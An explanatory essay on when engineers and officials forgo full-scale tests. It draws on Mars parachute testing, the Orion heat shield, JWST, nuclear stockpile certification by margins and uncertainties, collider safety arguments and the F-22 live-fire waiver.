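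Every American Mars lander since Viking has used a version of its parachute. *ASPIRE Aerodynamic Models and Flight Performance* (Muppidi, 2021) describes how engineers replaced the original Dacron with nylon and Kevlar, made the parachutes larger, and accepted higher loads with smaller margins. They tested small models and checked the strength of the full-size parachutes at subsonic speed, but they did not repeat the supersonic tests.

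They had an argument for this. The Viking tests had shown that the shape opened properly at supersonic speed, so a new parachute only had to be strong enough, and engineers could check its strength by opening it in slower, denser air and pulling on it with more than the load they expected at Mars. They can estimate that load from

F = 2kqS

where q is the dynamic pressure (half the density of the air times the square of the speed), S is the area of the open parachute seen from the front, and k is a constant that engineers estimate from earlier flights, usually about 0.8. For a parachute 15.7 metres across when open, with k at 0.76 and a dynamic pressure of 1,020 pascals, F is about 300,000 newtons, or 67,000 pounds of force.

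F is the total pull on the vehicle. It does not measure how stress is spread over the fabric, and the spread may be very uneven while a parachute is unfolding in a supersonic flow. The argument therefore also needed the assumption that a parachute that survives a large total load at subsonic speed will survive the stresses of a supersonic opening.

### Two torn parachutes

NASA's Low-Density Supersonic Decelerator (LDSD) project tested parachutes about 30 metres in diameter for heavier landers. The parachute used to land the Curiosity rover in 2012 was 21 metres in diameter. For each test, a balloon and then a rocket motor carried a saucer-shaped vehicle into the thin air high above the Pacific, near Hawaii.

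On the first flight, on 28 June 2014, the parachute ripped very early in its inflation. The engineers changed the design and flew again on 8 June 2015. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident in finding fix for test parachute failure*, the new parachute deployed at about 2.35 times the speed of sound. SpaceNews reports that it opened fully, or nearly so, and tore apart a split second later.

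In JPL's *NASA Parachute Engineers Have Appetite for Destruction*, the project's manager, Mark Adler, said the first parachute design had a limit of 80,000 pounds in normal use. The engineers expected it to break only at 120,000 pounds, and after the first failure they planned to test this by pulling one apart with a rocket sled.

The LDSD flights undermined the assumption behind the subsonic tests. Sonneveldt, O'Farrell and Clark (2018), in *Overview of the First Two Flights of the ASPIRE Supersonic Parachute Test*, concluded that, for at least some parachutes, stresses may be lower in subsonic tests than in supersonic flight. Roelke, Green and Dutta, in *Advanced Supersonic Parachute Inflation Research Experiment-2 (ASPIRE2) Parachute Modeling*, add that the greatest stress in the fabric did not necessarily coincide with the greatest total load. A canopy that had survived an extra-heavy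 pull at subsonic speed might therefore tear in a supersonic opening at or even below its rated load. The engineers had measured their margin by total load, which did not capture what was making the fabric fail.

The failures were weaker evidence against the disk-gap-band parachute itself. Dutta, Karlgaard and colleagues point out in *Advanced Supersonic Parachute Inflation Research Experiments Pre-flight Trajectory Modeling and Post-flight Reconstruction* that the LDSD parachutes had a different design, were larger, and opened at above Mach 2, whereas Curiosity's had opened at Mach 1.7. But the test method was the same. Engineers had also reviewed Curiosity's landing and found that its parachute had a smaller strength margin than those of earlier missions. The landing had succeeded anyway, so it had given them no reason to worry.

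### ASPIRE: testing at full size and speed

NASA's next rover, Perseverance, was going to use a parachute the same size as Curiosity's. In 2016 the rover's project started ASPIRE, the Advanced Supersonic Parachute Inflation Research Experiments, to test full-size disk-gap-band parachutes at supersonic speed for the first time in over 40 years. A sounding rocket carried each parachute from Virginia to an altitude of about 50 kilometres. On the way down, the payload fired out the parachute at a height where the air is about as dense as it is 10 kilometres above Mars.

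| Flight | Parachute | Planned peak load (pounds) | Actual peak load (pounds) | Mach number when open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2017 | Copy of Curiosity's | 35,000 | 32,400 | 1.77 |
| 31 March 2018 | Strengthened | 47,000 | 55,800 | 1.97 |
| 7 September 2018 | Strengthened | 70,000 | 67,400 | 1.85 |

All three parachutes survived. JPL's *Mars 2020 Parachute a Go* (2018) describes the last load as the highest any supersonic parachute had ever withstood, and about 85 per cent more than scientists expected at Mars. Muppidi, O'Farrell and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of Supersonic Parachutes behind Slender Bodies*, give the expected load as 35,000 pounds, which would make the margin 93 per cent. Engineers also set a flight limit load, the highest load they think the mission could impose. Dutta and colleagues report that the last flight aimed at 140 per cent of that limit, which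 puts the limit at about 50,000 pounds and the margin over it at about 35 per cent. This margin is the better measure because it allows for the expected load being wrong. In the second flight, for example, the load was 19 per cent higher than planned.

ASPIRE had exceptions of its own, and Muppidi describes how engineers dealt with some of them. Mars has a carbon dioxide atmosphere, so they simulated a parachute in air and in carbon dioxide at the same Mach number and dynamic pressure, and the average drag differed by only 2 per cent. The test payload was also 0.7 metres across, compared with 4.5 metres for a Mars capsule, and left a narrower wake. In the simulations, a parachute had about 15 per cent more drag behind the thin payload than behind the capsule, so the test was probably harsher than Mars in this respect.

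The payload weighed about 1.2 tonnes and slowed quickly once the parachute opened. A heavier capsule would keep its parachute in supersonic flow for longer, so the flights were better evidence about the opening than about the seconds that followed. Only two strengthened parachutes had flown, too few to reveal an occasional sewing fault.

JPL's *Testing Proves Its Worth With Successful Mars Parachute Deployment* reports that the strengthened design worked at Mars in February 2021. ASPIRE also casts doubt on the need for the earlier shortcut, because it showed that engineers could test a full-size disk-gap-band parachute at the right speed and air density, even though they could not rehearse a landing on Mars. NASA had gone four decades without such a test.

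The follow-up, ASPIRE2, was meant to test the parachute for a much heavier lander that would help bring samples back from Mars. The parachute would be 24 metres in diameter and open at Mach 2.1 or more, outside the range that the earlier flights had covered. The engineers intended to load it to as much as 1.4 times what the mission required. They planned the test for early 2026, but NASA began to reconsider the whole sample-return campaign in late 2024, and Roelke and colleagues later wrote that the test "would have involved" these conditions. A future lander with a parachute of this kind will still need evidence from such conditions.

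### The Orion heat shield

The subsonic parachute tests were too gentle to reveal the fault. Ground tests of the heat shield on Orion, the capsule that carries Artemis crews, missed a fault because they were too harsh.

The Orion capsule returns from the Moon at about 11 kilometres per second. Its heat shield is covered with blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it heats up, carrying the heat off with it. On the uncrewed Artemis I mission in December 2022, the capsule made a skip entry, in which it dipped into the atmosphere, rose again and then made its final descent. It landed safely and the cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature, but engineers later found more than 100 places where charred material had broken off the shield in pieces instead of wearing away evenly.

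NASA's engineers took about 200 samples from Orion's heat shield and ran more than 100 heating tests, many of them in arc jets, which blow electrically heated gas over a sample. In December 2024 NASA announced why the shield had cracked. Its material, Avcoat, gives off gas inside as it heats up. The tests before the flight used stronger heating than Orion experienced between its two dips into the atmosphere, and the char formed quickly and let the gas out. In flight, the outside heating weakened between the dips while the material underneath stayed hot and kept producing gas. The char was not porous enough to release the gas, so pressure built up and cracked the surface. Engineers reproduced the cracks in the arc jets once they copied the gentler heating.

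A harsher test is the cautious choice only if harsher conditions always make the fault more likely. For Avcoat, the fault was most likely under conditions in the middle of the range. Because engineers often treat harsher tests as cautious, one working through a list of exceptions could easily have marked "more heat than in flight" as a difference on the safe side.

By then the shield for Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, was already attached to its capsule. NASA kept the shield and shortened the distance the capsule would fly between entering the atmosphere and splashing down, so that the Avcoat would spend less time in the conditions that had trapped the gas. It planned to make the Avcoat more porous for later capsules.

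There was a reasonable case for this. NASA had a full-size shield that had returned from the Moon, an explanation that fitted the damage, and tests that could reproduce the damage. A new shield would have meant a long delay, and another flight without a crew would have used up a very expensive rocket. The case was weaker on similarity, because an arc jet heats a small sample while the shield is five metres across, and on residual risk, because no Orion had returned from the Moon on the new path that the four crew members would take.

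Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had spent years researching heat shields, was among those who publicly opposed the decision. He argued that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to predict it, and that its managers were reasoning as they had before the losses of the Shuttles Challenger and Columbia. The dispute was over how much the arc jet tests proved. Engineers who reproduce a crack in a sample have found conditions that cause it, but to promise that no dangerous piece will come off a whole shield on a new path, they also need to know how cracks start, grow and join up across many blocks.

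In April 2026 Artemis II flew around the Moon and brought its crew home safely, but this is only weak evidence that NASA was right about the heat shield. Suppose that before the flight an observer thought NASA and its critics equally likely to be right, and put the chance of losing the crew through the heat shield at 1 in 1,000 if NASA was right and 1 in 10 if the critics were. A safe return was then 99.9 per cent likely if NASA was right and 90 per cent likely if the critics were, so after the landing the observer should raise the chance that NASA was right from 50 per cent to about 53. These numbers are invented, but the shift will be small whenever both sides expected the crew to survive, even if the critics' estimate of the risk was far too high to accept for a crew.

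Engineers can learn much more from the recovered shield, as they did from the fired valves in the Mars Observer investigation. NASA's explanation predicts much less cracking on the new path than on Artemis I, and engineers can test that directly by counting the cracks and measuring their depth and position. Even a shield without cracks would be evidence only for the new path, and would not show that a crew could have flown the old one safely.

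### The James Webb Space Telescope

NASA launched the James Webb Space Telescope on 25 December 2021 without testing the whole observatory at its working temperature. The telescope works at about −230 °C, behind a sunshield the size of a tennis court whose other side faces the Sun. No chamber was big enough to hold the unfolded observatory with one side hot and the other that cold.

So NASA tested the telescope in parts. In 2017 it cooled the mirrors and instruments together for about 100 days in a huge chamber in Houston built for the Apollo programme. It tested the sunshield and the body of the spacecraft separately, and used computer models and a one-third-scale copy of the shield to predict how well it would block heat. It also unfolded the real shield at room temperature and under Earth's gravity, and in 2017 engineers found tears in it that they could still repair.

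Testing a system in halves is safest when the halves affect each other in only a few ways, all of which engineers can measure. Webb's halves affected each other largely through heat leaking past the shield, which engineers could study with a scale model and allow for with a margin. Failures during unfolding were harder to guard against. The observatory had more than 300 parts that could each have ended the mission by failing, and it would be 1.5 million kilometres away, where no astronaut could reach it.

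Webb unfolded without a serious fault in January 2022. Its designers had no way to repair a torn sunshield after launch, but they had made the main mirror adjustable. Each of its 18 segments has motors, and over the following weeks controllers on the ground used them to align the segments, so the mirror did not have to be perfectly aligned at launch.

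## Safety margins, uncertainty and errors in the safety argument

Webb's engineers built in a margin to allow for heat leaking past the sunshield. Whether a margin is big enough depends on how wrong the predictions could be. The scientists who look after American nuclear weapons have a formal method for comparing a margin with the possible error in the predictions.

The United States last exploded a nuclear device in September 1992. Since then its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have had to judge without nuclear tests whether ageing warheads would still work. They rely on computer simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and records of more than 1,000 past tests. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the laboratories' directors must tell the energy secretary in writing every year whether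 the weapons are safe and reliable and whether nuclear testing needs to resume.

### Margin divided by uncertainty

In 2001 the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The GAO, the audit office of Congress, later reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the laboratories, had adopted QMU as its main method for assessing and certifying warheads.

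Scientists break the explosion into critical stages and set a performance gate for each, meaning a range that some measured quantity has to reach for the weapon to work. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* sets out the arithmetic for a gate with a minimum. V is the best estimate of the quantity at the low end of its expected range, and T is the best estimate of the minimum needed. U₁ is how far the true value might fall below V, and U₂ is how far the true minimum might lie above T. Then

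M = V − T and U = U₁ + U₂,

and the measure of confidence is the ratio M/U. When it is greater than 1, the lowest credible performance is still above the highest credible minimum.

Suppose a stage needs 100 units of energy and scientists predict that it will produce 130. They think the output could be up to 12 units lower than predicted and the minimum up to 8 units higher. The margin is 30, the uncertainty is 20, and M/U is 1.5. In the worst credible case, the stage produces 118 units and needs 108. If ageing reduces the output by 2 units a year, the ratio falls to 1 after five years, so the laboratories should replace the ageing part before then. The National Academies considered the ratio most useful for tracking changes like this.

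The ratio is harder to interpret as a chance of failure. If the two errors in the example are independent and normally distributed, the stage has about a 1 in 50 chance of falling short when 12 and 8 are each one standard deviation, and about a 1 in 60,000 chance when they are each two. M/U is 1.5 in both cases. When the National Academies reviewed the method in 2008, the laboratories had not agreed whether "uncertainty" meant one standard deviation or two.

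### The 2008 review

The National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, carried out the review at Congress's request. Its committee called QMU "a sound and valuable framework" and recommended using it more, but found serious gaps in how the laboratories estimated the uncertainty, U.

They mostly varied the inputs to their simulations to see how much the results changed. This does not capture errors in the simulations themselves, such as physics that they treat crudely or omit. The simulations also contained four adjustable settings that stood in for processes nobody fully understood. Scientists tuned these settings to match old test data, and the committee considered them the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion. The list of gates was also incomplete, and the method relied heavily on the judgement of experienced weapons designers, whose numbers were likely to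 shrink.

The committee used two invented cases, each with a 10 per cent chance that a single weapon fails, to show why the source of the uncertainty matters. In the first, loose manufacturing makes 10 per cent of the weapons fail, so using two raises the chance of at least one success from 90 to 99 per cent. In the second, the weapons are practically identical, and there is a 10 per cent chance that scientists are wrong about a property of the material and none will work, so a second weapon does not help.

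The laboratories had a partial answer to the criticism of U. They said they tried to make U cover the whole range of possible values, and because they knew that U itself was uncertain, they wanted M/U to be well above 1. A ratio that high protects against moderate errors in U, but it can't show how large an omitted effect might be. A senior manager at Sandia conceded that quantifying uncertainty was still a goal and "not a reality". Supporters of the method can also point out that the laboratories never relied on the ratio alone, since they checked the simulations against old test data and new non-nuclear experiments.

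Those checks are strongest for the designs that the United States has already exploded. The National Research Council thought the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if the warhead was sufficiently "close" to tested designs, but the laboratories had no agreed way to measure closeness. This similarity condition may soon matter in practice. Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans* reports that two senators wrote to the defense secretary to ask about plans for new lower-yield weapons.

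### Whether the United States will test again

On 30 October 2025, President Donald Trump said the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would be "non-critical explosions", which involve no self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*).

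The policy has remained unsettled. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He did not rule out underground nuclear explosions, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax (*State Dept*, 2026). In May, Wright said that explosive tests were unnecessary, though the president could still choose them (ExchangeMonitor, *Wright*, 2026). In August another State Department official said that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing (Salem, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, 2026).

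On 30 September the NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. No US nuclear test had been reported by early December 2026. The United States has signed but never ratified the 1996 treaty banning such tests. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States among nine countries whose missing ratifications keep the treaty from entering into force.

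Officials who favour testing mainly argue that Russia and China have secretly carried out small nuclear explosions, which both deny. These officials have not shown that QMU has failed. *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, in the American Foreign Service Association's magazine, includes the view of Jill Hruby, a former head of the NNSA, that very small tests would provide extra information but the laboratories don't need them to maintain the stockpile.

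### The bomb that nobody tested in 1945

The scientists who built the first nuclear weapons had two designs and fully tested only one. The gun-type bomb fired one piece of uranium into another. The implosion bomb used explosives to squeeze plutonium from all sides. The team exploded an implosion device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. Three weeks later an American aircraft dropped a gun-type bomb on Hiroshima, the first of its kind ever exploded.

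The builders had good evidence that the gun-type bomb would work. Engineers understood guns well, and the team had repeatedly fired this one with ordinary uranium in place of enriched uranium. Physicists had separately measured in the laboratory how enriched uranium behaved. Together, these experiments covered the main ways the bomb could fail, and the physicists could calculate how the gun and the enriched uranium would work together.

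The implosion bomb needed many explosive charges to act together almost perfectly, and early trials with substitute metals had gone badly. Even a good trial with a substitute couldn't show how large a nuclear explosion the compressed plutonium would produce. Before Trinity, the scientists bet on the yield, with guesses ranging from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, and the actual yield was about 20,000 tons.

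The builders also had too little enriched uranium for a test. By the summer of 1945 the factories had made only enough for one bomb, so a test would have used up the weapon. Reactors were producing plutonium fast enough to supply Trinity and another bomb within weeks. The shortage explains why the builders wanted to skip the uranium test, but their case for skipping it would have been much weaker if the uranium design had been the doubtful one.

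The builders counted a dud or an accidental explosion on their own side as failure, but not the deaths in Hiroshima, which the weapon was meant to cause. The gun-type design was the riskier one in a crash. William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of the weapon, had seen bombers crash on take-off, so he finished arming it in the air.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, or 15 megatons. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as five to six megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives six to seven. The designers had expected one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel to contribute almost nothing, but it reacted and greatly increased the yield.

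According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, servicemen assigned to the test series and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One crew member died. The wind added to the harm by carrying fallout towards inhabited islands.

Suppose the planners had applied QMU and made arrangements that were safe up to 10 megatons. With a best estimate of 6 and an uncertainty of 2, the margin would have been 4 and M/U would have been 2, which looks comfortable. The actual yield was 15 megatons, 9 above the estimate. The calculation had omitted a reaction, and uncertainty calculated within a model does not cover what the model leaves out. More precise measurements of the reactions it did include would have reduced U and raised M/U without correcting the omission.

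Predictions could also be too high. A different design, tested in the same series a few weeks later, gave about a tenth of its predicted yield.

Bravo was itself a full-scale test, and it revealed a reaction that the designers had neglected, as such tests are meant to, but it also caused the harm. Exploding a bomb of that size underground would not have been practical, and the planners had based their precautions on the same prediction that the test was meant to check.

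### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo as an example of a general problem with very low risk estimates. The authors, who worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is right. The full probability is

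P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed),

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument behind the estimate.

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the overall chance of disaster. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

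The result depends heavily on the chance of harm if the argument is flawed, which is the hardest number to estimate:

| Chance of harm if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

In the last row the correction only doubles the report's figure, which would change few decisions. So the argument shows that a tiny risk estimate can't be used alone, not that every such estimate is far too low. Somebody also has to consider what would happen if the estimate were wrong.

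Ord and colleagues roughly estimate how often arguments are flawed from the rate at which journals retract papers. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a crude guide. It may be too high for a safety report on a famous hazard, which gets more checking than a typical medical paper, but it may also be too low because many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

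It is more informative to ask where a particular argument could go wrong. Ord and colleagues separate the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nineteenth-century physics did not include radioactive heat, which was a failure of theory. Castle Bravo's designers knew the relevant physics but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric, which was an error of calculation. The argument is sound only if all three parts hold, so

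P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct).

If the three parts of the argument have 99.99, 99.9 and 99.9 per cent chances of being sound, the argument has about a 1 in 500 chance of being flawed. Redoing the calculations more carefully would at best halve that chance.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Nobody could test this at full scale, because a test that went badly would ignite the atmosphere.

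Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon concluded that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The calculations showed that hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report in 1946, a year after Trinity. They calculated that the safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, fell to about 1.6 in the worst case, at temperatures far beyond what any bomb then planned could produce in a large volume of air. They also asked for further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

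Suppose the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was one in a thousand, and the chance of ignition if there was a flaw was also one in a thousand. These figures are invented, but together they give a one in a million chance of killing everyone. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance meant 2,300 expected deaths, without counting later generations. That is a large risk for a few physicists working in secret to judge. Arthur Compton, who directed part of the project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that the limit had been about three chances in a million. Bethe denied that there had been any such probability.

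One in a thousand is probably too high for the chance of ignition given a flaw. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at these temperatures, so Konopinski and colleagues deliberately assumed a rate about as high as it could be. If that rate was wrong, the real danger was therefore probably smaller than calculated. Castle Bravo's designers, by contrast, treated an uncertain reaction as negligible. Assuming a high fusion rate does not protect against a mistake about how hot air loses energy, but physicists understood that much better.

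### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva started up, some people worried that they might destroy the Earth. They feared that a collision might create a black hole that grew, or a clump of "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself. It might also tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light.

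Here there is a natural full-scale test. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. To compare them with a collider, physicists calculate how much energy a cosmic ray needs to make an equally violent collision with a particle at rest. For two protons this is

E = s / (2m),

where s is the square of the collider's total collision energy and m is the proton's mass in energy units. The LHC's design energy was 14 trillion electronvolts and a proton's mass is about 0.94 billion, so E is about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. Detectors have recorded cosmic rays with 1,000 times as much. Nature has therefore made collisions at the LHC's energy and well above it, far more often than the collider will.

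An important difference between the natural test and the collider is the speed of what they create. Anything a cosmic ray creates moves very fast and might pass straight through the Earth before it could do damage. Two beams that collide head-on can create something almost at rest, which the Earth's gravity could hold. In the spacecraft engineers' terms, this difference is an exception that could hide a fault.

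Physicists used cosmic rays that collide with each other in space to assess the risk of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) producing dangerous strange matter. If such collisions produced dangerous clumps, magnetic fields would slow the clumps down, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would explode more often than astronomers observe. A 1999 analysis used this argument to put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times that upper limit.

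In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety reasoning that RHIC had relied on for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be alive to notice if it had been destroyed. They avoided the problem by using the Earth's formation date. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, and the Earth formed fairly late. Their bound on the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Correcting the flaw didn't reveal a higher risk, which is some evidence that a flaw in an argument of this kind need not be dangerous.

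For black holes at the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published three arguments in 2008, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

- Several theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once.
- If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes too, and the Earth would have stopped them.
- If it were stable and neutral, it would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or cosmic rays would have made similar black holes that destroyed dense stars such as white dwarfs. Astronomers can see that old white dwarfs still exist.

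If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a million. The real chance is probably higher, because the arguments rely on some of the same physics. But the last one depends mainly on how ordinary matter falls into a black hole and on the ages of stars, so a mistake about evaporation would not undermine it.

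Giddings and Mangano did not give a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure can only describe the risk if the physics is right. No argument made by people is reliable enough to support it, since even a one in a trillion chance that the argument was flawed would be vastly larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

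Ord and colleagues worked out how reliable the LHC's safety case would have to be. With 6.5 billion people alive, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 requires the chance of disaster to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and wanted more analysis before the collider ran. The survival of stars provides part of that justification, because it doesn't depend on every step in the physicists' argument being right.

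### Objections

When a risk is estimated at one in a billion, the true figure could be much higher but hardly any lower. Critics can object that extra uncertainty could lower a risk as easily as raise it, and Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary estimates. The correction matters little for a moderate estimate. It might change a 10 per cent risk to 10.001 per cent.

Another objection is that no argument is certain, so the reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to cause a disaster than not dropping it. This works for pencils, but some cases are harder to judge because people may disagree about whether a proposed mechanism is plausible enough to count. A collider's critics, for example, could describe a mechanism for disaster, although no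 established theory predicted that it would operate.

Ord and colleagues' argument also applies to itself, since it may contain a mistake. They calculate that even with a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the weighted average of the two estimates is about one in ten million, 100 times the report's figure.

In practice, neither the chance of a flaw nor the chance of harm given a flaw can be measured for a unique system. Engineers can estimate a failure rate when they can run many trials, but a single safety argument has no such record, so opponents of a project can pick high numbers and its supporters can pick low ones. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend work that would make a flaw less likely or easier to find, such as having separate teams repeat the calculations and assigning one group to argue for the danger. They also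 suggest checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. A group assigned to ask which neglected reactions would matter most if they turned out to be strong could have helped Castle Bravo's designers.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay comparing the risks of AI with the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, discusses a related worry called Pascal's mugging, in which someone wins any argument by threatening a big enough disaster, however unlikely. The essay argues that the worry doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. If those estimates are right, the possibility of a hidden flaw adds little to them. That possibility matters much more when a developer argues that the risk from a system is close to zero.

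## Laws that let a full-scale test be waived

A developer often needs legal approval from an official to use a system without a full-scale test. In the United States, Congress and three agencies have written rules for such decisions about weapons, nuclear reactors, certain drugs and nuclear waste. Only the weapons law provides for a waiver in the strict sense. The reactor and drug rules let an applicant submit other evidence instead, and the waste rule requires no full-scale test because one would take thousands of years.

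### Live-fire tests of weapons

In the 1980s, experience with the Army's Bradley Fighting Vehicle, an armoured troop carrier, convinced many people that the military was not doing enough to find out whether crews would survive a hit. Congress passed the live-fire test law in 1986. It is now section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, and was section 2366 until 2022.

The law covers major weapon systems with features that protect their users, along with missiles and large munitions programmes. Before such a vehicle or aircraft can go beyond a low initial rate of production, testers must fire at it with munitions like those it would probably face in combat. The target must be the complete system, carrying its usual fuel and explosives. The programme pays for the tests from its own budget and must hold them early enough to correct any weakness in the design. The secretary of defense then reports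 the results to Congress.

The law sets no pass mark, so the secretary can report that a vehicle did badly and still approve full production. The law ensures that Congress hears about a weakness but doesn't require anyone to fix it.

The secretary can waive the test by certifying to Congress that it would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical". The certification is normally due by Milestone B, the decision to begin engineering development. The secretary must also send Congress a report that explains how the department will evaluate the system instead and assesses the alternatives. A clause Congress added in 1994 describes one substitute, in which testers fire at components and larger sections, and analysts add design studies, simulations and data from past combat. According to an earlier study from the National Academies Press, a waiver request goes from the service buying the weapon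 up the chain of command to the secretary. In time of war or mobilization, the president can suspend any part of the law.

The deadline is early so that engineers who won't be shooting at a complete system can plan better tests of the parts, and so that Congress can object before the programme has spent much money.

### The F-22's late request

The Air Force designed the F-22, a stealth fighter, to enter enemy airspace and shoot down other aircraft before they could detect it. The programme passed the milestone for engineering development in June 1991 with no waiver and no plan to fire at a complete F-22 in a test.

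The National Research Council's *Origin of Testing Requirements*, a chapter of its 1995 report on the F-22, explains how this happened. The Defense Department's guidelines were unclear, and the services had come to believe they could skip the full test if early tests on parts showed no weakness. But by October 1991 Brigadier General James Fain, who ran the F-22 programme, had learned that the department's lawyers disagreed. Fain recommended asking for a waiver, but the department did not ask for one until 1993. James O'Bryon, the Pentagon's deputy director for live-fire testing, had left meetings with Fain in 1991 understanding that the Air Force would test a complete aircraft. In August 1992 he complained to the Air Force that its plan fell "seriously short of the requirements of the law".

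Air Force officials apparently hoped that an earlier National Research Council committee, which was studying the law, might recommend a weaker requirement. In January 1993 the committee concluded that the law required a test of the complete aircraft unless the secretary waived it. It also found the services reluctant to ask for waivers and recommended that waivers carry no stigma. On 8 October 1993 the department's general counsel sent Congress a draft bill that would allow a waiver after the deadline.

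The reason was the test's cost, which the Air Force put at about $250 million. Aviation Week's *F-22 live-fire waiver would avoid $250 million waste* explains that the department would have had to buy an extra aircraft and then destroy it. Congress did not agree straight away and told the secretary to have the National Research Council study whether a waiver was desirable.

### The National Research Council's answer

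The new committee recommended the waiver. It doubted that the test would teach engineers much, according to the National Research Council's *Executive Summary* of the 1995 report. Even a fully fuelled and armed F-22 would be sitting on the ground, without the stresses and airflow of flight. An enemy could hit the aircraft in practically endless ways, and testers would have only a few shots. If, hypothetically, a hit anywhere on a certain 5 per cent of the aircraft would destroy it in an unforeseen way, three random shots would have about a 14 per cent chance of finding the weakness. Testers can choose their targets, but they would have no particular reason to aim at a spot they considered safe.

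Supporters of the test pointed out that $250 million was less than half a per cent of the programme's cost. The committee replied that affordability was not the issue, because even with another $250 million to study the aircraft's vulnerability, it would not have spent the money on a full test. It admitted, though, that this was expert judgement, since nobody had a mature method for comparing the benefits of such tests with their costs.

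The other argument for the test was that it might reveal something nobody had thought of, as rehearsals with complete spacecraft often have. The committee considered this but still preferred to build up from components to large sections. Tests of the F-22's wing gave some support to both sides. The National Research Council's *Sufficiency of F-22 Testing Plans* reports that engineers had designed the wing to survive an 8-inch hole in its skin and the loss of one spar, a beam that runs along the wing. They were unsure how to predict the pressure created by a projectile passing through a full fuel tank. When testers fired at a section with three composite spars, all three failed, along with the entire skin panel. The designers added five titanium spars. In later tests on larger sections, the damage stayed mostly between the titanium spars, and engineers predicted that a wing with this damage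 could still carry the load of a 4-g manoeuvre.

Testing a part found a serious weakness while the design could still change. A production aircraft would have been available too late for that. But the engineers had considered the structure invulnerable and were badly wrong, which is a reason to be wary of their predictions about parts that nobody had shot at together.

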